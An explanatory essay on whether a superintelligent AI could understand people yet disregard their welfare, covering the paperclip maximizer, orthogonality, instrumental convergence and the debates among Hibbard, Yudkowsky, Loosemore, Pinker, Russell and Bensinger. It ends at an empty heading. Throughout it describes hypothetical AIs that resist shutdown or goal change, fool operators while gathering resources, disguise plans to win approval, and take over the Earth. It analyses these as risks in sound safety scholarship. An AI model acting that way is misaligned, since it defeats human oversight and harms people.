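# Whether a highly capable AI could pursue a goal while failing to model the human consequences of its actions

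## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

The paperclip maximizer is a thought experiment about an artificial intelligence (AI) that is far more capable than any person and whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), in which well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing the machine's goal system. Making paperclips becomes its top goal. The machine resists any attempt to change that goal, and turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Humanity dies out in the process, although the machine bears it no malice.

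To take over the Earth, this machine has to get past operators, governments and armies, so it needs to understand how people think and predict what they will do. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) describes it as clever enough to fool humans while it gathers resources. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect far better than the best human minds at nearly everything, including "general wisdom, and social skills". How could a machine that clever fail to recognize what its actions do to people? The psychologist Steven Pinker, in Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, mocks the idea of an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains and "imbecilic" enough to wreak havoc through simple misunderstanding.

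Some of the oddness comes from the way people retell the story. In the popular version, somebody asks for paperclips and the machine takes the request too literally, which looks like a failure of understanding. In Bostrom's version, the programmers build in the wrong goal and the machine pursues it correctly. According to LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky mentioned the idea first, on a mailing list, and has since explained that he intended a different lesson, in which people give the AI some other goal and its internal processes settle on one that looks arbitrary to humans.

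*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) names two kinds of error. Goal misspecification happens when people state a goal so loosely that a system can pursue it in ways they did not intend. Goal misgeneralization happens when a system learns a goal that produces the intended behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Either error could occur whether the system knows a great deal about people or very little, so how much it knows is a separate question.

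### Four abilities under one name

"Modelling human consequences" can refer to four abilities. One is predicting how people will react, such as whether they will buy, protest, sue or try to switch the AI off.

Another is knowing what people meant by an instruction. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to stop bumping into furniture. The programmer connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper. The Roomba started driving backward, which satisfied the reward as written, but it still bumped into furniture.

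Another ability is predicting how an action will affect people's welfare, meaning what they want, need and experience. These effects are the "human consequences" in the question, as distinct from how people will react to the action. The last ability is giving that welfare weight when choosing what to do. The other abilities concern prediction, and much of the dispute is over whether this one can stay separate from them.

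A firm planning a dam above a town shows how one of these abilities can exist without the others. The firm will earn its money from the electricity. Its lawyers and pollsters can work out which households will sell early, which will go to court and how the council will vote. Its managers know what the ministry meant by a clause about "minimal disruption to residents", and that a much narrower reading would pass an audit. Its hydrologists expect the town's wells to run dry within five years, and its doctors can say what that will do to the people who drink from them. The firm can have any or all of this knowledge and still pick the design that sells the most electricity, because the townspeople's loss counts against a design only if the firm's criteria for ranking designs include it.

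One kind of knowledge can also exist without the others, at least to a degree. A firm with excellent lawyers but no hydrologists might foresee every lawsuit over land and still fail to foresee the damage to wells, since nobody sues over a harm that has not yet appeared. If it had hydrologists but no pollsters, it could predict that damage precisely and still be surprised by the public protests.

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) republishes answers to the public in which the physicist Stephen Hawking used a similar case. Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, but if there is an anthill in the region to be flooded, "too bad for the ants". This is an easy case because ants cannot sue, so the engineer can get by without knowing anything about them. The firm has good reason to study townspeople closely, since they could take it to court. The example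 doesn't settle the harder question of whether studying people's reactions closely would also teach the firm about their welfare.

### How a goal-directed system chooses

On the standard account, a goal-directed system needs a world model and an objective to choose an action. The world model is whatever the system uses to predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that researchers also use the term for an internal picture that makes sense of the present situation. The strongest predictors will probably need such a picture to start from. The objective, or goal, is the standard by which the system ranks outcomes.

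Choosing then goes in steps. For each action open to it, the system uses its world model to list the possible outcomes and to estimate how likely each one is. The objective gives every outcome a score. The system multiplies each score by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. In symbols, the value of an action *a* is

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

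where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability, according to the world model, of outcome *o* if the system does *a*, and U(*o*) is the score of that outcome under the objective. EU stands for expected utility, and economists call U a utility function.

Theorists use this picture partly because of the expected utility theorem, a result from economics. In a 2008 conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro explained the theorem as showing that an agent can be exploited unless it behaves as if it were maximizing some utility function (Omohundro 2009, *AGI-08 Talk*). For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will pay for one trip after another and never end up better off.

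Many real systems never calculate the sum explicitly. The mathematician Lionel Levine treats agency as a matter of degree, with a thermostat near one end and a chess engine that plans many moves ahead further along. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) argues that talking about an AI agent's goals and beliefs is an increasingly useful way to describe and predict its behaviour.

Levine also illustrates why both parts matter. A drone's goal determines whether it delivers a pizza or a bomb. But even the pizza drone is dangerous if its map marks a highway as the delivery address, because it will land its cargo among moving cars. A system might even have a world model but no goal to pursue in the world. Bengio and colleagues propose to build such a system, called Scientist AI, to explain and predict events, including human behaviour, without acting to bring anything about.

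### Ignorance, indifference and concern

Invented figures for the dam, in millions of dollars, make the remaining distinctions exact. A high dam would earn 100 but dry out the town's wells, while a low dam would earn 80 and leave the wells alone. Residents have a one-in-ten chance of delaying the high dam, which would cost the firm 50. A firm that counts only money values the high dam at 100 − 0.1 × 50 = 95 and the low dam at 80, so it builds the high one.

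If that firm has read its hydrologists' report, it is showing indifference, which means it predicts the human consequences and gives them no weight in its choice. Another firm would subtract 30 from the score for the loss of the wells, but it never sent anyone to look at them, so it also scores the high dam at 95 and builds it. This is ignorance, the failure to represent or predict the human consequences at all. The two firms look the same to the town until somebody gives them the report. The ignorant firm then rescores the high dam at 65 and switches to the low one, while the indifferent firm still builds the high one.

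Residents can still get the indifferent firm to build a low dam by organising. If this raises the chance of a delay from 10 to 60 per cent, the high dam is worth only 70 and the firm changes its plan. The wells are safe for as long as the residents stay organised. Concern, by contrast, is the weight a system gives to human welfare for its own sake, and not only because people could help or hinder it. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes the same situation on a larger scale, with a superintelligence whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Promoting human welfare might for a time be its best way to get more decimals, but once it expected to get more by destroying humanity, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn".

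Concern also comes in amounts. A firm that priced the wells at 5 would score the high dam at 90 and build it anyway.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define indifference mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions, each of which can be in various states. The agent has a utility function for each region and chooses the feasible strategy with the highest total utility. It is indifferent to a region if its utility function for that region is constant, so that every state of the region has the same value. Because the agent knows exactly how each action changes each region, the model isolates indifference from ignorance. It is therefore a poor guide to how often a real system would fail through indifference rather than ignorance. Benson-Tilsen and Soares also concede that dividing the world into independent regions is not entirely realistic.

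Outside such models, indifference can lead to ignorance. In the usual formal treatment, as Bostrom notes, information that will never affect a decision has no value to the agent. An indifferent firm therefore has no reason to pay for a survey of the wells, unless the survey would also help it foresee the lawsuits.

### Orthogonality and instrumental goals

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Bostrom, who named the thesis, uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is deliberately narrower than what some philosophers mean by rationality, and Bostrom takes no stand on whether a fully rational agent would need more than this skill. The thesis allows for a few exceptions: a very unintelligent system might lack the memory to hold complicated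 goals, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is or how hard it would be to build. Bostrom says in a note that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a goal that respects people. He separately guesses that a goal such as calculating pi would be technically easier to build in than human welfare.

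A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because doing so helps it achieve a further goal. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

Omohundro's standard example is a robot whose utility function rewards only winning chess games against good players. The robot can't win any more games if someone unplugs it, so preventing that becomes a subgoal. If the roboticist seems likely to keep trying, killing the roboticist becomes a subgoal too, because "nothing in the simple chess utility function gives a negative weight to murder" (Omohundro 2013, *Rational agents have universal drives*). The robot also has a reason to rob banks, since extra money would buy chess books and tutors. The robot is indifferent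 in the sense above. It has to predict what the roboticist will do, but the example doesn't specify whether it knows anything about what dying would mean to the roboticist.

Bostrom restates the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some instrumental goals are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) lists self-improvement, self-preservation, preserving the system's present goals, and acquiring resources as such goals. Bostrom is wary of the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to file them.

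Pinker and the AI researcher Richard Loosemore hold that a machine able to overpower people would have to understand them, and so could not wreck their lives by misunderstanding them. The writer Rob Bensinger answers that a machine can understand people without caring about them. Other critics hold that real intelligence includes judging one's own goals, so a truly intelligent machine would not keep pursuing a goal like making paperclips. A fourth position is that nobody would build such a machine, or put it in charge of anything, without first finding out how it behaves. The four positions differ on how much a capable goal-seeker must represent about people, whether an AI that understands human values can easily be given them, and whether today's AI agents, when they do harm, do it from ignorance or from indifference.

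## The view that a machine able to overpower people would have to understand them

### The smiling faces

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to build very intelligent machines that love people. Engineers would first train fairly simple machines to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a more intelligent machine as its emotional values, so that people's happiness rewarded it and their unhappiness punished it. Five years later Yudkowsky circulated a draft book chapter that used this proposal as an example of technical failure. He asked whether a superintelligence would fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces if its recogniser classified a tiny picture of a smiley face the same way as a smiling human face.

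Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called the assumptions behind Yudkowsky's scenario contradictory, because the AI is intelligent enough to control the galaxy and yet "cannot distinguish a tiny smiley face from a human face". The objection has force because taking over a galaxy means defeating everyone who resists, which a machine couldn't do if it couldn't tell a person from a drawing.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky debated this by email in June 2006, under the heading *Re: Two draft papers*. Hibbard (2006) objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that molecular smileys would certainly not fool it. Yudkowsky (2006) replied the next day that the machine looks foolish only when compared with what its programmers wanted. The AI is its code, he argued, so it doesn't get to review that code and reject it for doing the wrong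 thing. While the AI is young and weak, it can't make molecular smileys, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, the frowns of its programmers matter very little to it compared with a vast number of tiny smiling faces.

Hibbard (2006) then asked whether Yudkowsky meant a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Yudkowsky (2006) meant friendliness. A superintelligence, or even an ordinary neural network, can easily tell a molecular smiley from a smiling person, since the two produce different images. But it may not classify those images as "smile" and "not a smile" the way the programmers would, because nothing in an image determines which category it belongs to.

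A learner has to use some built-in preference to choose among the ways of sorting that fit its examples, and that preference may not match ours. For instance, an image of three black-or-white pixels can take 2³ = 8 forms, and there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort those forms into two groups. If the programmers label four of the forms, 2⁴ = 16 sortings still fit every label but differ on the other four. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky considers a black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side, which can take 2^65,536 forms, and the number of ways to sort them is 2 raised to that number. He illustrates the possible mismatch with a story, possibly untrue, about a neural network that learned to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It passed the researchers' tests but failed the Pentagon's, because it had learned to recognise the weather from photographs that showed tanks on cloudy days and empty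 forest on sunny ones.

Hibbard (2006) argues that people agree almost unanimously about what counts as human, and that they rely on such agreement all the time to understand each other. A sufficiently intelligent mind would learn to classify as people do "if its reinforcement value for learning classifications is to agree with humans". This applies only to a machine whose objective already rewards it for agreeing with people. A machine without that objective could learn exactly what people call a smile and still draw its reward from something else.

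Hibbard and Yudkowsky largely agreed about what the machine would know, but disagreed about whether its knowledge would reach the part of the machine that assigns the reward. In Hibbard's 2001 design it couldn't, because the engineers freeze the recogniser before the machine becomes intelligent. Hibbard had already replaced that design in 2004 with one in which the machine keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when people agree that it has done this correctly. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem, because the new machine would mass-produce whatever fit its concept of agreement, such as things resembling programmers who say yes. He argued that even a flawless concept might not help, since an AI could classify every human expression exactly as Hibbard would and still tear off people's faces, wire them into permanent smiles and start making copies.

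Hibbard also asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger version of the proposal and listed six features it should have. The machine would recognise people's emotions as accurately as any human and would model what makes each person happy in the long run. It would also score dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it had no motive to kill unhappy people. Hibbard would not need that last rule if excellent knowledge of human happiness were enough to keep people safe. This concession would have helped Yudkowsky's case, but Yudkowsky dismissed the whole list as rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. Hibbard kept working on the problem, and the references in Hibbard's later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), include a paper called *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors*.

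### Loosemore's argument from fallibility

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, built Hibbard's charge into a general argument. The title case comes from Gary Marcus, who wrote in The New Yorker in 2012 that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous dopamine drip. Luke Muehlhauser, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had a variant in which a superintelligence rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars. If a person seriously suggested this, Loosemore remarks, most of us would question that person's sanity. Why should the same suggestion count as superintelligence when a machine makes it? Set out as premises, the argument runs:

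1. The machine in the scenario is superintelligent, and reasons and plans so well that nobody can stop it.
2. A machine that intelligent knows that its own reasoning can go wrong.
3. When it proposes the drip as a way to make people happy, its programmers protest. Their protest is overwhelming evidence that an error in its design or its reasoning produced the plan.
4. The machine goes ahead anyway, so it must treat its own conclusions as beyond question. Loosemore calls this the "doctrine of logical infallibility".
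5. A machine that knows it is fallible and acts as if it were infallible has a contradiction at the centre of its reasoning.
6. No machine could become superintelligent, or remain so, with a contradiction like that inside it.

If all six hold, the machine in the scenario cannot exist.

Loosemore gives several reasons, basic enough for a first-year student to understand, why the machine would know it is fallible. Its more abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, new information can overturn its beliefs, and its probabilities contain errors. Its engineers may keep revising its reasoning software. It also has limited time, so it must cut its searches short, and where it stops can change the answer.

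In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore responds to the objection that a superintelligence could simply live with the contradiction. He argues that a machine that ignores overwhelming evidence about the drip has probably been ignoring overwhelming evidence since its "childhood", and so could never have learned enough to become dangerous. This is the best part of the argument because it explains why the flaw would matter long before the machine could threaten anyone.

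None of the premises in Loosemore's argument mentions human values. Loosemore accuses the machine of reasoning badly by its own standards, so saying that critics naively expect machines to share human morals doesn't answer the argument. In a reply to a reader, Loosemore also denied having merely redefined "superintelligence" to mean anything too clever to make this mistake. Similarly, people can deny that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg without redefining "sea slug", because there are good reasons to think that sea slugs can't bite through bone. This defence is fair if the contradiction is real.

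### Doubting a belief and doubting a goal

The programmers' protest does not establish the doctrine of infallibility, because a machine can doubt any of its beliefs without having any reason to doubt its objective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the nanny's objective scores the strength of the pleasure signals in human brains. The nanny gives the drip a 90 per cent chance of scoring 100 and otherwise expects 0, so the plan has an expected score of 90. Giving people better housing, medicine and company would certainly score 60. An engineer then warns that the pumps clog. The nanny checks, cuts the drip's chance of success to 40 per cent, rescores the plan at 40 and switches to the second plan. It has corrected a mistaken belief, as a fallible reasoner should, while keeping the same objective.

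Suppose instead that the engineer protests that nobody meant this by happiness. The nanny believes this. It concludes that the programmers wrote its objective incorrectly, and it may even be able to identify the faulty line of code. The drip is still worth 90, because the objective scores pleasure signals and doesn't include the programmers' intentions. The nanny has not treated any conclusion as infallible, so the contradiction in premise 5 never arises. Its earlier development need not have been full of blunders either, since it took good advice about pumps and presumably about everything else that affected its score.

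An early commenter on Loosemore's longer version put the same reply in terms of code, using B001 for what the programmers wrote and B002 for what they should have written. The commenter asked why a machine programmed to maximise B001 would rewrite itself to maximise B002, even if it realised that B001 isn't what people mean by benevolence. Loosemore answered that this only repeated the standard argument, which he said the paper had already shown to be incoherent. But the paper's case for incoherence depends on treating the programmers' protest as evidence that the machine has made an error. The programmers made the error, and the machine can agree with them about it. Another reader asked whether a drive to seek the truth would make the machine care about real benevolence. Such a drive would give the machine a reason to find out what benevolence is, but would not by itself make the machine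 care about it.

Loosemore's argument works against a different machine. In the designs Loosemore attacks, which the paper calls "canonical logical AI", the goal is a statement in the same language as the machine's beliefs. If that statement is "make humans happy", the machine must work out what "happy" covers before it can act, and this is a question about the world that it can get wrong. What the programmers say is evidence about the goal, so a machine that ignored their protest would be reasoning badly. It is therefore incoherent to describe a superintelligence that sincerely tries to do what people mean by happiness, hears everyone object to a dopamine drip, and still concludes that this is what they meant.

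People who warn about AI have sometimes described machines that fail to understand what people want. Muehlhauser credits the machine in the jar story with "motivations of benevolence towards humanity". In Quanta Magazine, Mitchell writes that alignment researchers think machines that can't work out what people want from them threaten humanity's existence. Loosemore and Hibbard have a case against that account of the danger. Loosemore's main example, the "Golem Genie", fits the account less well. It comes from Muehlhauser and Helm's (2012) *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, and is a very powerful machine that accepts only precise specifications of rules and values. Loosemore reads the genie's literalness as a plain statement of the infallibility doctrine, but Muehlhauser and Helm use it to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. Their genie could treat all its beliefs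 as fallible and still do harm because somebody gave it the wrong specification.

### Checking plans with the programmers

To address the gap between a machine's objective and what its programmers intended, Loosemore proposes "checking code" that compares each plan with what the programmers say they want. He quotes Yudkowsky calling the idea "extremely good". Yudkowsky then takes most of this back, arguing that a machine told to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do so best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore finds this absurd and asks "why did it rewire their brains before asking them?", since the machine would have to consult the programmers before it acts.

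Yudkowsky and Loosemore are describing different designs. Yudkowsky's machine tries to increase satisfaction, and rewiring the programmers is one way to do that. Loosemore's machine must get the programmers' approval before it carries out any plan. That includes a plan to rewire them, which they will reject. Loosemore adds that Yudkowsky's machine goes wrong only because it puts efficiency above everything else, and that engineers could easily rank efficiency lower.

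Loosemore has the stronger argument here. The veto does block the rewiring, at least if it covers everything the machine does, including how it describes its plans. A machine seeking approval could present the drip as "a universal programme of mood support". To catch that, the checking code has to define honest description and uncoerced approval, and Yudkowsky warned that programmers could get such code wrong as well. The veto also gives human approval a weight that the rest of the objective does not. It makes the machine defer to people, but the machine's intelligence doesn't supply that deference, so its designers have to think of it and install it correctly.

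Loosemore would rather spread the checking through the whole design, as in a "swarm relaxation intelligence". Such a system consists of a great many small elements, most of which don't represent anything in particular, joined by weak constraints. Each constraint pushes the system slightly towards some state and can be outweighed by others, and the system settles where it satisfies as many of them as it can. It has no single goal statement and doesn't choose by calculating utilities. Its motives also depend on many weak constraints, so no single badly written line can control it. The drip plan would conflict with thousands of these constraints at once, since it uses force, the patients scream, doctors call it harm and the programmers have said no. Loosemore points out that nobody has built a logical AI with human-level general intelligence, whereas the roughly seven billion people alive in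 2014 were all swarm relaxation intelligences.

Loosemore's argument has held up rather well as a forecast about engineering. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are much closer to his swarm than to a set of logical propositions, although their developers still train them by optimising numerical scores. The argument is weaker as a case for safety, because the seven billion human examples include torturers and swindlers, some of whom understand their victims very well. Spreading an objective over a million constraints makes it harder for one mistake to ruin it, but doesn't determine what the constraints favour, so a person or training process still has to make the patients' screams count against the plan.

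Loosemore finally claims that even a badly designed logical AI would notice the contradiction inside it and rebuild itself as a swarm, with the checking code in charge. It would do this for its own stability, not out of regard for people. But if there is no contradiction, the AI has no such motive. A machine has good reason to repair faults that interfere with its objective, but the nanny would not regard the objective itself as a fault.

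### Pinker on what intelligence includes

Pinker reaches a similar conclusion from a definition of intelligence. In Popular Science, Pinker describes an AI that floods a town while regulating the water behind a dam, the paperclip maximizer, and AIs that pursue human happiness through dopamine drips or molecular smiley faces, and calls all these scenarios self-refuting, partly because nobody would give such a machine control without testing it. Pinker also argues that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "is intelligence", not an add-on that engineers might forget to install, and that the same is true of the ability to work out what a speaker means in context. Pinker illustrates the lack of this second ability with a robot from the television comedy Get Smart that is told to "Grab the waiter" and hoists the maitre d' over its head.

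It is hard to dispute that a machine able to overpower people would have to understand what they mean when they speak. A machine that shot out the bulb when asked to "kill the light" would be useless even as a household robot. But understanding a request doesn't determine what the machine will do in response.

Balancing conflicting goals is harder to assess, because it depends on which goals the machine has. The firm that built the high dam balanced income against delay well. More skill would have improved its estimate of the delay, but it still would not have taken the wells into account.

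Earlier in the same article, Pinker seems to agree. In reply to people who fear that clever machines will want to dominate us, Pinker writes that "Being smart is not the same as wanting something" and that goals are extraneous to intelligence. Pinker adds that a designed mind could just as well resemble the shmoos, comic-strip creatures who use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for human diners. But if a clever machine could have that goal, it could also have the goal of making paperclips.

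Both halves of the article can be right if intelligence means skill at balancing whatever goals a system already has, but then the weight given to human welfare depends on whoever supplied the goals. If intelligence also includes giving weight to what other people want, clever machines would be considerate, but goals would no longer be extraneous to intelligence. Pinker needs the narrower meaning to answer the fear of domination and the wider one to argue that the paperclip story is self-refuting. His own definition, the ability to find novel ways to attain a goal, is the narrower one, and a paperclip maximizer satisfies it.

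Pinker discussed this with Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on a June 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast, but did not settle it. He called the orthogonality thesis a "fancy-schmancy" way to refer to the philosopher David Hume's distinction between our goals and our intelligence. He said that when systems reproduce past discrimination against women and minorities, the fault need not be a lack of intelligence, since "we've given it the wrong goal". People who worry about an AI that makes paperclips also blame the goal. Yet Pinker insisted that a super-optimizer with a single goal would be "self-evidently unintelligent". Even a car has brakes, a muffler and a catalytic converter as well as an engine, because its designers have more than one goal.

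The car example is the most consistent version of Pinker's view, in which engineers give a machine many goals and its intelligence balances them. Russell replied that the number of goals is irrelevant, because any set of them adds up to one ranking of possible futures, and the important thing is whether that ranking matches ours. An objective with a thousand terms may leave out a million others that nobody thought to include. Lists of what people value never mention the colour of the sky, for instance, though many people would be upset if someone turned it orange with pink stripes. An optimizer will typically push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme if that improves its score even slightly. A machine whose objective counted only schools and hospitals would turn the sky orange to gain one more hospital bed, even if it knew how people would feel about it.

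Pinker answered that the frightening stories all feature an AI with a single goal, which nobody is likely to build and empower. Russell didn't find it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI would destroy us, since we would probably get early warnings. By then they were arguing about what engineers will do, and neither relied on the machine being ignorant of people.

Pinker rejects a single scale of brainpower and calls intelligence a "contraption of gadgets", each with its own kind of knowledge. Richard Hanania, introducing a later email exchange with Pinker, says he suggested that arguments about general intelligence in psychology may have primed people to see intelligence as one linear scale running across species and machines. But if Pinker is right about the gadgets, brilliance in one area is little evidence of competence in another. A machine could then be very good at rewiring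 brains and very bad at understanding people, which is the combination that Pinker calls self-refuting. Pinker would have to show that getting power over people takes the same gadget as understanding them to rule this out.

### Courts, markets and elections

Pinker comes close to this view in his 2019 essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*. He argues that a machine trying to improve itself would need faster processors, power supplies and robots, and couldn't get them unless its human victims worked to give it control of much of the engineered world. Without people's cooperation, it would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". Pinker also complains that prophets of disaster forget how much norms, laws and institutions can restrain a technology.

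Pinker means this as a reason to think that no machine could take over. It can also support the claim that any machine that did take over would understand people. To get a court ruling, a machine must predict what a judge will find persuasive and what a clerk will refuse to file. To corner a market, it must predict what buyers will want and what would make them panic. To run a firm, it must keep its staff from resigning or talking to reporters. To win an election, it must work out what voters hope for and what they would never forgive. All these people will face new situations, so the machine needs some model of what they want, fear and believe, not just a record of their past behaviour.

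A machine that modeled people well enough to overpower them could hardly miss the larger human consequences of its plans. If it didn't know that people object to being drugged, for example, it would campaign openly on a plan to put them on dopamine drips and lose the election. To hide a plan until resistance is useless, it has to know which parts people would resist, and people resist most fiercely what they expect to hurt them. In this version of the argument, the machine needs its knowledge of people to gain power. That makes the argument stronger than Hibbard's, which required only a machine that could tell a face from a drawing.

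This knowledge best covers harms that people would notice and act on, and is less complete for damage that nobody foresees, like the loss of the town's wells. It may also no longer apply after a takeover, when people live in conditions that no voter or judge has ever faced. A machine that could win by force or sabotage, with little help from anyone, would need to understand fewer people, and in less depth. How much any capable planner must represent is partly a mathematical question, and some formal results on world models bear on it.

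Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that a machine able to subvert human institutions knows, at least in outline, what its plans will do to people. That rules out ignorance as the explanation for an obvious catastrophe, such as turning everyone into paperclips. To conclude that people are safe, one must also assume that the machine will value human welfare for its own sake, and enough to outweigh whatever it stands to gain. Hibbard, Loosemore and Pinker all rely on designers to build this in, Hibbard through a reward for human happiness, Loosemore through checking code and a mass of constraints, and Pinker through engineers who put in all the right goals.

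A machine could understand people well enough to subvert their institutions without caring what happens to them. A swindler, for example, studies what victims want more closely than most of their friends do, in order to get their money. Like a dam-building firm facing organised residents, a machine that regards people only as possible obstacles has reason to keep them content only while they can still sue it, vote against it or switch it off.

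## The view that a machine can understand people and not care

### The wisher's mistake

Bensinger's 2013 essay answers an early version of Loosemore's argument that an AI confused enough to choose the dopamine drip could never have become powerful. In the essay's story, a person summons a superintelligence, wishes for it to fulfil their values, and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher tries to work out why. A machine too stupid to understand the wish or too weak to grant it would not be a superintelligence. A machine would hate the wisher only if a builder had made it hateful, and no builder had done so. The wisher concludes that the disaster is impossible.

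Each of these steps is reasonable, but the list of explanations omits the possibility that the machine understood the wish, had the power to grant it, and did not care what the wisher meant. Bensinger suggests that people overlook this possibility because the genies in stories are usually either malicious or incompetent.

The image of AI as a bumbling genie is still popular. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) uses it to describe AI agents that misread requests. A friend might bring hot coffee to someone who wanted it iced, and an AI agent sent for coffee might buy a coffee plantation. More context or a clarifying question would prevent such mistakes, because the agent is trying to bring what the person wants. Neither would help with Bensinger's genie, which already knows what the person wants.

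Indifference is also easier to produce than hatred. It only requires an objective that leaves people out, which programmers can write by accident. A machine that hates people needs an objective that refers to them and counts their suffering as a gain. Bensinger uses this difference to rule out the hateful genie. The same reasoning would make a caring genie just as unlikely if nobody were trying to build one, but some people are, so its likelihood also depends on how good they are at it.

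### Why the understanding comes too late

Bensinger argues that programmers cannot simply tell a superintelligence to pursue what people value, even if it would understand those values, because they have to write its objective before it exists. They first write a "seed", a fairly simple AI that becomes the superintelligence by rewriting itself. They base the seed's objective on their own incomplete understanding of human values. The seed uses that objective to decide which changes to make to itself, and so does each later version. By the time the machine understands human values better than any human, that knowledge is in its world model, but its objective still descends from what the programmers wrote.

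The programmers might try to get around this by telling the seed to drop its first goal once it is clever enough to know what is good for people, and to pursue that instead. Bensinger points out that they have to write this instruction in code too. The seed needs a test for recognising the right new goal, and if the programmers get the test slightly wrong, it will adopt a slightly wrong goal.

The founders of the dam-building firm could make the same mistake. Suppose they want the firm to serve the public but aren't sure what that involves, so they write in the charter that a plan serves the public if the residents' association votes for it. Twenty years later, the managers know exactly what would be good for the town, but they also know that giving forty households free electricity would swing the vote. This bribe would satisfy the charter as well as an honest plan would, and it would cost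 the firm less.

Bensinger adds that the machine could predict that its programmers would wish they had written a different objective if they knew what it was doing. Like the nanny that can find the faulty line in its own code, it has no reason to act on this prediction unless its objective already gives weight to the programmers' wishes.

This argument is strongest for the kind of machine Bensinger had in mind, whose programmers write an objective by hand into a simple system that then improves itself. It is weaker if a system learns what people value before anyone chooses its objective, because whoever chooses it can then use what the system has learned. Proposals to program a machine to do what we mean rely on using the system's knowledge in this way.

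### A wish without a mind

Bensinger's essay follows up several older ones, including Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, which describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine with no beliefs or feelings. The device contains a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, and its owner can set a different chance of a reset for each outcome. Suppose the owner tosses a fair coin and sets the chance of a reset at 99 per cent for heads and 1 per cent for tails. The two sides come up equally often, but heads is kept one time in a hundred and tails 99 times, so the odds of ending up with tails are 99 to 1.

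In Yudkowsky's story, the pump's owner uses a wheelchair and is outside a burning building where their mother is trapped. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, so the owner shows it a photograph of her and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building. The gas main then explodes and throws her body high into the air.

Some invented figures show how the pump could favour such a freak event. Suppose that without the pump, there is a one-in-ten chance that a firefighter carries the mother to the pavement, and a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the gas main explodes and throws her across the street. The pump keeps one in a million of the futures in which she reaches the pavement and one in a hundred of those in which she lands across the street. Multiplying these chances gives one in ten million for the rescue and one in a million for the explosion, so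 the explosion is ten times as likely to be the outcome.

Forbidding explosions doesn't fix the wish, because the mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. The owner could add a term for her survival, but also cares whether she has burns, whether the rescue terrifies her and, to a lesser extent, whether the family dog gets out. The pump's original objective depends only on her distance from the building, so the pump can sacrifice everything else about her, much as the machine that counted only schools and hospitals could turn the sky orange.

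Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes "an entire human morality", which probably goes too far. One reader replied that when a preference is hard to work out, getting it wrong usually does little harm. Someone who wishes for a long life may not know whether they would rather have 200 years with a 20 per cent chance of a painful death or 201 years with a 21 per cent chance, and wouldn't much mind getting the wrong one. They would strongly object to being turned into a fungal colony, but that preference is easy to predict. A tolerable wish might therefore need only the large and obvious parts of human morality, though even these would be a lot to write into a pump whose only tools are scanners and pattern matching.

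Some people have since cited the essay as proof that Yudkowsky expected AI to have great trouble understanding human values. In May 2024 he added a note rejecting this reading. He points out that the pump isn't an AI, and that the essay is about how much information it takes to specify what people value. The amount of information affects how hard it is to make a machine want the right things, not what the machine could understand. But since the pump knows nothing, it can't illustrate a machine that foresees the mother's death and disregards it.

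### Making people smile

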